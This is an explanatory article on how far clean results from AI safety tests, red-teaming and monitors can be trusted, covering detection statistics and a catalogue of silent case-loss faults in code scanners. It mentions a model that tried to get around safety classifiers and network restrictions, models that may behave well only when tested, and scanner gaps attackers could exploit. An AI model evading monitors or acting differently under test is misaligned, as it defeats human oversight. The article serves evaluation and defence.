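# What AI safety tools can and cannot detect, and how they should say so

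## What does a safety tool tell you when it finds nothing?

AI safety tools are programs that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour or monitor them for it while people use them. Companies that build large AI models, and the outside bodies that check their work, get much of their evidence that a model is safe enough to release from these tools. Very often that evidence is a report with no findings, known as a clean or null result. The value of a clean result depends on what the tool examined and how well.

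### The tools and their readers

An evaluation harness is software that selects test cases, runs them on a model, scores the answers and writes the report. The UK government's AI Security Institute offers one for free, called *Inspect*. Its introductory exercise uses short stories in which someone moves an object while another character is out of the room, and the model has to work out where that character will look for it. A dataset holds the stories and the right answers, a "solver" gives each story to the model, and a "scorer", which may itself be an AI model, grades the reply. The person running the test then reads the results in a log. A safety test uses dangerous requests instead of stories, and the scorer checks whether the model complied.

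A red-team tool searches for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. NVIDIA's free program garak has more than 190 probes for weaknesses such as leaking data or producing toxic text. Each probe sends the model a set of prompts and, according to garak's *FAQ*, collects several responses to every prompt, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

A monitor reviews an AI's activity in actual use and flags what looks harmful. In an October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), a small, cheap model would scan the AI's outputs, a stronger model would examine anything suspicious, and human reviewers would take the cases that need judgement. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company now also plans to log all of its own critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security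 threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems.

The first person to read a tool's report is usually the engineer who ran it, who can go back to the raw record. An auditor can too, if the developer hands it over. The file that garak writes for each run, for example, contains the prompts, responses and scores. Few of the report's other readers will ever open such a file. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators as users of evaluation reports. At NVIDIA, red-team findings feed into decisions about releasing models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes developers passing results on through safety reports and press releases, and regulators starting to treat those results as the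 main empirical basis for oversight.

Instead, they see a document that somebody wrote using the tool's report. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use; *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A system card is a developer's public account of an AI system and how the developer tested it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) explains that, unlike a model card, it covers the data and the product around the model as well as the model itself. A risk report, as Anthropic uses the term, assesses the overall risk from the company's models every three to six months and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive approves it, the board and at least 200 employees receive it, outside reviewers comment on it in some circumstances, and the public gets a redacted version.

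### Three readings of a clean result

Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, studied twelve programs that use a language model to search source code for security flaws. He writes that when such a program reports nothing, the code may be free of flaws, or the model may have read flawed code and judged it safe. Alternatively, the flawed code may never have reached the model, or the model may have found the flaw and a later step discarded the finding. The report usually looks the same in all four cases.

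Evron built a file with a serious flaw in it, and six of the programs discarded it before it reached their models, five of them without notice. A silent drop is a case that a tool skips or discards without mentioning the loss in the material its user should read. Evron did not measure how often silent drops happen in real projects. He tested only security scanners, though he expects other programs built around language models to have the same problem.

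The same three readings apply to model testing. Suppose a harness sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and reports no harmful replies. The model may have refused every time. It may have complied once, and the scorer wrongly marked the reply as harmless. Or the connection may have failed on forty requests, and the harness counted the empty replies as refusals. With a monitor, the equivalent of the failed connection is a conversation that was never logged.

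Models are harder to test than code in one respect. A flaw in source code exists before the scan begins, but harmful behaviour in a model appears only when some input triggers it. If none of a red-team tool's prompts triggers the behaviour, even an excellent scorer has nothing to detect.

Even the right prompt may need several tries to expose a failure. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) includes a test that imitates ordinary practice by sampling at most three responses per prompt. Every model produced at least one harmful response, but such responses were so rare that they barely changed the scores for whole categories of harm. Even for a model with a higher failure rate, about two thirds of the prompts produced no failures. Someone reading only the scores would probably have called the models satisfactory. That conclusion assumes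 that a prompt that caused no trouble in three tries will cause none in heavy use, but three tries are weak evidence of that.

What to do next depends on which reading is correct. A better scorer may help if the scorer misjudged a reply, but it won't help if the reply never arrived. Evron likewise says of his scanners that upgrading the model does not remove losses that occur before or after the model runs. He advises users to read a clean report as "no finding was produced" rather than "there is nothing to find".

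### From coverage to problems reported

Two measurements help to separate these readings, and people often confuse them. Coverage is the share of the relevant cases, harms or activity that a tool examines. The miss rate is the share of real problems, among the cases it did examine, that it fails to flag. (Statisticians more often quote recall, the share it does flag; the miss rate is one minus recall.)

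One monitor might check every conversation on a service but detect only half of the harmful ones. Another might check a random half of the conversations and detect every harmful one among them. Both catch half of the harmful conversations, but the maker of the first can advertise complete coverage and the maker of the second can advertise a miss rate of zero.

To know how much a tool really catches, one has to follow a problem all the way to the report. Four things must happen to it in turn, and the chance that they all do is

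P(in scope) × P(examined, if in scope) × P(flagged, if examined) × P(reported, if flagged).

A problem is in scope if it belongs to the tool's threat model, the stated set of harms, actors and routes that the test is supposed to address. It counts as examined if it reaches the part of the tool that checks for problems, and most silent drops happen before that point. The third factor is recall, the share of examined problems that the tool flags. The last is whether a flagged problem reaches the reader, since a filter may, for example, discard a correct finding as a duplicate.

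Public-health officials have long thought about disease surveillance this way. In guidelines from 2001, the US agency CDC explains that a surveillance system's sensitivity depends on whether cases occur in the population under surveillance, whether they come to the attention of a clinic or laboratory, and whether anyone then identifies and reports them. The agency extends the scheme to telephone surveys, which lose people without a telephone at the start and people who misunderstand the question later. Veterinary epidemiologists calculate the probability of detection from the steps involved. *Relative Contribution of Each Component of the French Ante-Mortem Surveillance System*, a 2021 study of tuberculosis in cattle, multiplies the probabilities along each path to detection and adds the results.

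The following example uses invented figures to trace 100 real problems through a tool whose maker truthfully advertises that it catches 80% of the problems it examines.

| Step | Probability | Problems left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 0.90 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| Examined, if in scope | 0.95 | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| Flagged, if examined | 0.80 | 68.4 | 17.1 |
| Reported, if flagged | 0.98 | 67.0 | 1.4 |

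The product, 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98, is 0.67. So the tool advertised as catching 80% of problems reports 67% of them, although none of the other three steps looks bad by itself. Out of every 100 problems, 33 go unreported. A perfect detector, with a recall of 1.00, would raise the product only to 0.84, so about 17 of those 33 would be reported and the other 16 would still be missed.

The multiplication is exact as long as each probability is conditional on the step before it, but that condition is easy to break in practice. Recall measured on easy, well-formed examples may be too high for the problems that reach the detector in use. Similarly, a tool that examines 95% of all cases examines at least 95% of the problems only if problems are no more common among the cases it skips. Suppose the skipped 5% are very long conversations, and half of the in-scope problems occur in them. The second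 factor then falls from 0.95 to 0.50, and the tool reports 35% of the problems even though its advertised figure hasn't changed.

Outsiders usually have at most one of the four numbers. According to Evron, published evaluations of the code scanners measure things such as precision (the share of findings that are real) and cost, but not how many problems the scanners lose in their own steps. A reader who multiplies by recall alone is in effect assuming that the other factors are 1.

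The 67% is the chance that the tool reports a problem if there is one, not the probability that a system with a clean report is safe. The animal-disease models have the same form. *Vaccination of poultry against highly pathogenic avian influenza*, a 2024 report, describes estimating the chance that surveillance would detect an infection, assuming it is present at a specified level. To judge whether a system is safe, you also need some idea of how likely the problem was to begin with.

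### What a clean result allows someone to claim

A calibrated claim is exactly as strong as the evidence for it and states its scope and uncertainty. If a developer runs AdvBench, a public collection of 520 adversarial prompts, and sees nothing harmful, it can report, "We observed no harmful output in 520 prompts." But the test provides only a small part of the evidence needed to say "The model is safe," which is a prediction about every future use of the model.

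Kaur explains what the second sentence leaves out. She argues that a harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method, so it isn't a property of the model alone. Changing any of the last four changes the number even if the model stays the same. A sentence that mentions only the model therefore omits most of what produced the result. Even a safety case, whose purpose is to argue that something is safe, includes some of these conditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) ties the claim to a given context of operation in its definition of a safety case.

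The bare observation is true, but it leaves the reader to guess what to conclude from 520 clean prompts. Kaur wants laboratories to state the claim that a result supports instead. The imaginary developer might write: "On the 520 AdvBench prompts, in English, with one response each, our scorer flagged no harmful output. If the prompts are independent, the rate of flagged harm on prompts like these is below about one in 174, with 95% confidence. We did not test longer conversations or other languages." This lets a reader see which of the four steps the developer has evidence about.

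The limits in the last sentence of that statement are easiest to write if the developer settled them beforehand. *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. It says evaluators should define precisely what they are measuring before they start and acknowledge what they exclude, partly because the definition limits the claims anyone can make from the results.

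Calibration sometimes calls for stronger language. If a model with a given problem shows the harm in about one response in a hundred, it is unlikely to produce 520 clean responses, so according to Kaur, that result justifies a stronger statement than current system cards make. But if the harm appears only once in ten thousand responses, an unsafe model would probably produce 520 clean responses too, so the result does little to distinguish it from a safe one.

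## How much can a clean result prove?

Suppose a developer sends a model the 520 AdvBench prompts and sees no harmful output. Assume that every prompt reached the model, the scorer judged every reply correctly, and the prompts are independent, so knowing one result doesn't help you guess the next. The model could still produce harmful output at some low rate.

### The rule of three

Call the harm rate on prompts like these p. The chance that one prompt produces no harm is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent prompts all produce none is (1 − p)^n. If the harm rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 is very unlikely, with a chance of about 0.5%. If the rate is 0.1%, it happens 59% of the time. To find the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run has exactly a 5% chance:

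(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the rule gives 0.58%, and the exact solution is 0.57%, or one in 174.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out the rule in a 1983 medical article, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Medical authors had discussed it as early as 1975, and its origin is unknown, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods.

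Surgeons had the same problem as AI developers do now. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in these series had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The rule of three put the upper limit for that complication between 4 in 1,000 operations and 12 in 100, depending on the series. One of the reports had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and his colleagues thought such statements were premature or even irresponsible if they rested on a single study.

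The same reasoning applies to a recent AI result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 test scenarios in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 operated a web browser. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. If each scenario counts as an independent trial, the upper limit on the attackers' success rate is 2.3%. That is a good result for a browser agent, but it falls far short of showing that the problem is solved.

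The upper limit is a worst case and a poor estimate of the failure rate. For 520 clean prompts, the limit is one failure in 174 prompts, but that doesn't mean the model fails that often. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), an article in a statistics journal, warns that cautious upper limits may backfire when used in later calculations. It recommends combining the data with existing knowledge of the rate.

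The limit also covers only the harm that the scorer flags. If the scorer catches 80% of harmful replies instead of all of them, the limit on harm itself rises from 0.57% to 0.72%.

### How far a clean result should move belief

A regulator who reads that the harm rate is below 0.57% still has to decide how much more to trust the model. Kaur approaches this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a result is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe. She compares two possible harm rates, p_u for an unsafe model and p_s for an acceptable one, and in her main examples p_s is half of p_u. She chose a half because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For n clean prompts, the likelihood ratio is

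[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 means that the clean result is no evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence that the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose an unsafe model produces harm on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. The unsafe model is then (0.999 / 0.9995)^520, or 0.77, times as likely as the acceptable one to get through 520 prompts without producing harm. After a clean result, someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely would lower their estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 44%.

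With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio falls to 0.07, and the same person would go from 50% to about 7%. With rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, they would go from 50% to 49%. The developer runs the same 520 prompts and gets the same empty report in all three cases, but how much the report proves depends on how often an unsafe model would have failed.

The formula also works backwards. If a clean result has to bring the ratio down to some target τ, the number of prompts must be at least

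ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

which for rare harms is close to −ln τ / [p_u × (1 − r)], where r is p_s divided by p_u.

Kaur derives the target from how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should approve the release only once the odds that the model is unsafe have fallen to 1 to 100. If the regulator starts from even odds, the clean result has to shift them by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if an unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. A regulator with good grounds to trust the model would need fewer prompts, since starting odds of 1 to 10 would require only a tenfold shift.

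Kaur sets out in a table how many clean prompts a developer needs before making each of several claims:

| Claim | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a stated limit, with 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds have shifted twofold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe model had less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
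| The odds have shifted tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have shifted a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The first row has no minimum because even ten clean prompts yield a limit, though at 26% it is useless. AdvBench is large enough for a tenfold shift at a harm rate of 1%, but too small for even a twofold shift at 0.1%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for a twofold shift at 0.1% but only for the bare limit at 0.01%. That comparison is generous, because the 2,100 items are multiple-choice questions that don't try to elicit harmful behaviour.

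Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than the last one, which is even harder to show. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, they would detect it less than a quarter of the time. So a benchmark large enough to put an upper bound on one model's harm rate can still be much too small to show which of two models is safer.

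Kaur then asks what happens when there is a ceiling on the number of prompts anyone can afford. For a ceiling N, a clean result can reach the target only if the unsafe model's harm rate is above roughly

−ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

With 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds at least twofold only if the harm rate is about one in 72,000 or higher, and at least a hundredfold only if it is about one in 11,000 or higher. Below those rates, the variety of the prompts makes no difference. Kaur concludes that for such harms the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare in a model's output. Nobody has measured most of those rates well enough to know.

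### A clean result against a single failure

Kaur argues that one observed failure outweighs any number of clean results only when the harm is rare, though many critics of safety benchmarks assume that it always does. If exactly one of the 520 prompts produced harm, the likelihood ratio becomes (1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1). The table below converts her figures from bits into changes in the odds that the model is unsafe.

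| Harm rate of an unsafe model | After no harm in 520 | After one harm in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | divide by 14 | divide by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | divide by 3.7 | divide by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | divide by 1.3 | multiply by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | divide by 1.03 | multiply by 1.9 |
| 0.001% | divide by 1.003 | multiply by 2.0 |

For 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the unsafe harm rate is above about 0.13%. Below that, a single failure is stronger, and the gap widens as the rate falls. At a harm rate of 0.001%, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean result barely changes them. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so a benchmark ten times as large would lower it to about 0.013%.

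A clean sheet outweighs a single failure that counts against the model only when the unsafe model's harm rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. Above about 0.27%, by Kaur's formula, both results favour safety, which is why a single failure also lowers the odds in the top two rows. An unsafe model with a harm rate of 1% should fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three times, so a model that fails only once looks more like the acceptable one. Kaur explains this in the body of the paper, but her abstract describes the clean sheet as outweighing a single reproduced failure, which could suggest that a clean test can cancel out a bad one.

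A company may also want to know whether a model can produce certain dangerous instructions at all, however hard someone tries. On this question, a failure is always stronger evidence than a clean result. If a tester obtains such instructions, and the procedure had only a 1% chance of reporting them by mistake, the finding makes the odds that the model can produce them 100 times higher. A clean run hardly changes those odds, because a model that can produce the instructions but rarely does would have passed too.

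### When the trial is a campaign

So far we have assumed that the tester fixes the prompts in advance. Skilled red-teamers and many automated tools instead read each reply before writing the next prompt. Kaur's formula also covers this kind of testing if the two harm rates are replaced with the chance that the procedure succeeds against an unsafe model and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

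However, n now counts whole campaigns. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each one on the previous reply, the prompts are not independent, so together they count as one trial. A second trial means restarting the campaign with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. According to Kaur, evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting every prompt in a campaign as a trial.

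The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in tests of an earlier Anthropic model, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some attacks probably work quickly, while others hardly ever work, however often someone repeats them. A hundred failures of the same attack are therefore much weaker evidence that a model is secure than failures of a hundred different attacks.

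A clean campaign can still be very good evidence. Kaur imagines a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds that much at a harm rate of 0.1%. Three clean campaigns would lower them by a factor of more than 100.

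A more aggressive procedure might succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five clean campaigns with it would shift the odds by less than eightfold, which is less than the shift from a single clean campaign with the other procedure. If it succeeded against 90% of both, a clean campaign would be no evidence of which kind of model you had. A red-team report that gives only the success rate against unsafe models would show 90% for all three procedures. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two rates, so a tester has to measure the procedure on models known to be unsafe and also estimate how often it succeeds against acceptable ones.

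Even the single number is often less reliable than it looks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The newer technique had an attack success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. But the newer technique had 392 attempts at each harmful request and needed only one success, while the older one had a single attempt. With 392 independent attempts, a technique that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 98% of cases.

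Chouldechova and her colleagues then sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without using a jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies to each request at a setting that makes replies more random, and got at least one harmful reply for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although that study used a different scorer.

Scorers also introduce errors. Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example in which two systems each comply with half of the attacks, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both. Because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured attack success rate is 60% for the first and 46% for the second. A reader would think the second system is safer, but the difference comes entirely from the scoring.

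### Prompts from the same template

Fixed benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem. Their prompts are often variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation tends to refuse the others. A set of 520 such prompts therefore provides less information than 520 unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction, the design effect, which the sampling statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. If there are m prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template, the design effect is

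1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and dividing the number of prompts by it gives an effective sample size. Suppose that the 520 prompts come from 26 templates with 20 versions each, and that the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the effective sample is about 179. Putting that number into the rule of three would raise the upper limit on the harm rate from 0.57% to about 1.7%.

Kaur warns that this last step is only a heuristic. The design effect corrects the variance of an average, and an effective sample of 179 is not a count of real trials, so it doesn't belong in an exact formula for independent trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies from template to template. With the same correlation of 0.1, that model gives an upper limit of about 1.1%, considerably lower than the heuristic's. The heuristic is right that correlation weakens the evidence,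 but it overstates how much.

A correlation of 0.1 should not be taken as typical either. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions generated from rules, averages 45 questions per rule. It found correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 within a rule, which produced a design effect of about 40 and reduced thousands of questions to an effective sample of about 130. If the AdvBench-sized example had a correlation of 0.9, its 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 29 independent prompts, only slightly more than the number of templates.

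*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, reports a median correlation of only 0.001. This figure is for differences between pairs of models within broad subjects, such as law or physics, on a general-knowledge benchmark. The median design effect was still 1.9 because each subject has hundreds of questions, and it reached 31.5 for one pair of models. Neither benchmark measures harmful behaviour, so these results mainly show that developers have to calculate the correlation from their own data.

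Sometimes readers cannot tell what the developer counted. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. As a rate per prompt, that gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

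### How well the argument holds up

Kaur, the paper's only author, works at APIsec Research Labs. She writes that the mathematics is elementary and that the central bound dates from 1983. The formulas are correct for the situation they describe, but it is doubtful whether real tests resemble that situation.

If the alternative to an unsafe model were one that never produced harm, rather than one with half the harm rate, a hundredfold shift would take about half as many prompts. At a harm rate of 0.1%, that is about 4,600 instead of 9,204, which is still far more than current benchmarks contain. Many more prompts are needed when the two rates are close. If the acceptable rate were 90% of the unsafe one, the developer would need about 46,000. A developer who quotes a likelihood ratio in a safety case therefore has to state both rates, and the "acceptable" rate has to be one that someone would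 really accept, since half of an intolerable rate may still be intolerable for a catastrophic harm.

A bigger worry is that the 520 replies may not be independent, and templates are only part of the reason. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, all 520 replies have a common cause. Another 10,000 prompts of the same kind would then add almost no evidence about how the model behaves outside tests. Kaur makes this argument with a theorem from information theory.

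The assumed harm rates matter most, because a developer usually doesn't know how often an unsafe model would fail. Some worrying behaviour is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a test of 520 independent trials would give a clean result about 95% of the time or more.

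Experiments with small open models support the same conclusion. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When they took only the most predictable reply to each request, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one request (0.3%). When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of the requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

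That experiment also casts doubt on Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 prompts, since it involved more than three million responses per model. Those responses were repeated answers to 313 requests, so they don't count as three million independent trials, but the ceiling is a guess about budgets and could easily be too low for a large company.

Methods that avoid plain sampling pose a more serious challenge. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activations to create a less safe copy, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful response by how likely the original is to produce it compared with the copy. If the copy is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the usual approach.

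Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further by altering the model's weights. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could check independently. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the settings that were easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead and keep shifting effort towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They tried this on large modern models as well as small ones.

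Kaur had said that her boundary would move if someone found an adaptive method whose testing effort rises more slowly than the harm rate falls. Two months after her paper, Yang and his colleagues published results suggesting that such methods are possible. Her theorem still holds, because it covers only independent draws at the model's own harm rate. But her advice to give up on testing for very rare harms now looks too pessimistic, at least for a developer who can alter the model and specify the harm in advance.

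Angell, Yang and their colleagues have tested their methods only on small models, though, and both methods estimate the chance of harm for one prompt at a time. A small change in the prompt can make that estimate useless. Angell and his colleagues had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and for one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%. They found that estimates for many prompts together could predict the worst case among other rewordings from the same collection, which is more useful to a developer. But their method requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use it.

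## Where do testing harnesses lose cases without saying so?

The calculations above assume that every prompt reached the model and that the scorer read every reply correctly. Faults in a harness can make both assumptions false without appearing in the final report. Evron's October 2026 study of code scanners is mainly a catalogue of such faults.

Evron read the source code of twelve open-source scanners, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cisco, Visa and Capital One, each at one fixed version. Where the outcome depended on running the program, he ran the relevant stage by itself on a planted flaw, usually without the AI model, and inspected all the output a user would receive. He is not a neutral observer, because he maintains two of the scanners, OpenAnt and raptor, and works for Knostic, which makes OpenAnt. The study grew out of his efforts to improve those two, and they have the most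 entries in the catalogue, partly because he examined them most closely.

### When a loss counts as silent

A scanner that openly skips test files hasn't misled anyone, so Evron counts a loss as silent only if the scanner's output to the user doesn't disclose it. That output includes the report, the comment that the scanner posts on a proposed code change, the exit status that signals success or failure, and any file that the documentation lists as an output, but not console messages or logs. To disclose a loss, the scanner must either name the dropped item somewhere in this output or give a count of skipped items that changed because of the drop, in a way that lets a reader connect the two.

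A report that lists seven scanned files instead of eight fails this test, because readers can't tell from the total that a file is missing, let alone which one. Visa's scanner passes when it skips a folder of test files, because its report lists that folder by name as excluded.

The test is strict about console messages. The engineer running the scan would probably see them, but the managers and auditors who later rely on the report would not. The test is lenient about findings in documentation files, which Anthropic's scanner leaves out of the comment that reviewers read. Evron still counts these findings as disclosed because they appear in a separate results file.

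### Thirteen places to lose a flaw

Evron found thirteen points where a scanner can lose a real vulnerability. The table shows how many of the twelve scanners had a silent loss at each point.

| What goes wrong | Scanners with a silent loss |
|---|---|
| The file has no extension, or an unfamiliar one | 6 |
| A verification step rejects the finding or cannot read the model's reply | 4 |
| A keyword in the file's path or text causes a skip | 3 |
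| The scanner cannot see inside a block of code | 3 |
| A framework starts the code, so it looks unused | 2 |
| A rule ships with the scanner but never runs | 2 |
| The scanner reuses an outdated result | 2 |
| A function call has an unexpected number of arguments | 1 |
| A function has the same name as a built-in one | 1 |
| An older verdict overrides a new finding | 1 |
| The scan reaches a size, file or time limit | 1 |
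| A comment in the code suppresses the warning | 1 |
| A scan of recent changes ignores deleted and unchanged files | 1 |

Many scanners use a file's name to decide whether to scan it. The scanner from the carmaker Rivian skips any path that contains "log", presumably to avoid log files, so it never scans auth/login.py.

Harnesses also lose cases when they limit how much they analyse. OpenAnt has an option that caps the amount of code it analyses. When the cap is set, the scanner takes code in order of priority and skips whatever exceeds the cap without reporting the omission.

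Three scanners prompt a model for a verdict in a fixed format and record any other reply as "no vulnerability". Rivian's scanner checks whether the reply begins with "TRUE", so it would record a reply that began "Yes, this is a serious flaw" as "no vulnerability".

Stored results can also go stale. raptor saves the model's verdicts and reuses them instead of sending the same request again. The verdicts never expire, and raptor doesn't check which of its own versions produced them. After an update, it can therefore report unchanged code as clean based on a verdict that is months old.

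Some rules never run. Visa's scanner contains a finished analyser for unsafe deserialization, a flaw that can arise when a program rebuilds data from an untrusted source. None of the configurations shipped with the scanner turns the analyser on, and the scanner's report doesn't show that the check was skipped.

In one of its verification steps, raptor leaves a finding out of the results if the model is confident that it has found a flaw but no other analysis engine supports it. Raptor marks such a finding as clean or unverified. If the model only calls the code "suspicious", raptor keeps the finding. So when the other engines don't cover a piece of code, raptor is more likely to drop a confident warning about it than a hesitant one.

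Most of these steps exist to save money or reduce false alarms. A rule such as "Python files end in .py" describes typical code well enough, but a scanner that uses it to decide what counts as code can miss Python code in files without that extension.

Evron first put the flaw in an ordinary file, and all six scanners selected it. When he put the same flaw in a file with no extension in its name, all six dropped the file, although the surrounding application used it. Only Visa's scanner disclosed the loss. Four of the six dropped the file because it had no extension, so running several scanners is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because their rules can overlap. Evron ran only the file-selection stage, so he doesn't know whether a model that can open files by itself would have found the code. An attacker who knows a scanner's rules could also use such gaps to hide a flaw.

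Most of these losses happen before or after the model runs, so a better model would not fix them. For instance, OpenAnt's fixed steps remove 96.4% of functions before the model judges the rest. Most of the removed functions are probably harmless, so 96.4% is not a miss rate. A better model might help at the verification stage by rejecting fewer valid findings or following the required format more often.

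Evron chose the twelve scanners as illustrations. Six of the catalogue's thirteen entries are based on a single scanner, and three more are based on two. He reported the faults to the maintainers before publication, and they fixed many of them, including all those in OpenAnt and raptor. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that these losses happen in serious products, but it doesn't show how often they happen, and it can't be used to rank the products today.

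Evron's remedy adapts a principle of computer security. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. If a system instead lists who to keep out, a mistake tends to let people in, and nobody may notice. Evron concludes that a scanner must not record a failure as a pass, and must report "not analysed" separately from "clean".

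### Replies the scorer cannot read

Tests of AI models break the same rule, but the direction of the error depends on what is being tested. A scanner that loses a flaw always makes the code look safer. When a harness loses a correct answer, the model looks less able, which makes it seem safer only if the ability is dangerous, such as hacking. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, an empty reply can be counted as a refusal, which makes the model look safer.

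In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) retrained a small model that classifies entries in security logs. The model wrote "Threat Type" where the scoring code searched for "THREAT_TYPE". The code raised no error and marked every threat type wrong, so the model scored 0% on 50 examples. With a more tolerant scorer, the same replies scored 76%. Accuracy on threat severity was 58% with both scorers because the model's label for severity matched the one the code searched for.

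The tolerant scorer also merged detailed answers into broader categories, so the label may not explain the whole gap. The model's original developers had reported 68%, which suggests that a scorer can work for one version of a model and fail completely on the next. A score of 0% looks suspicious, but if the model had used the expected label half the time, it might have scored 38%, which someone could easily have taken for a real result.

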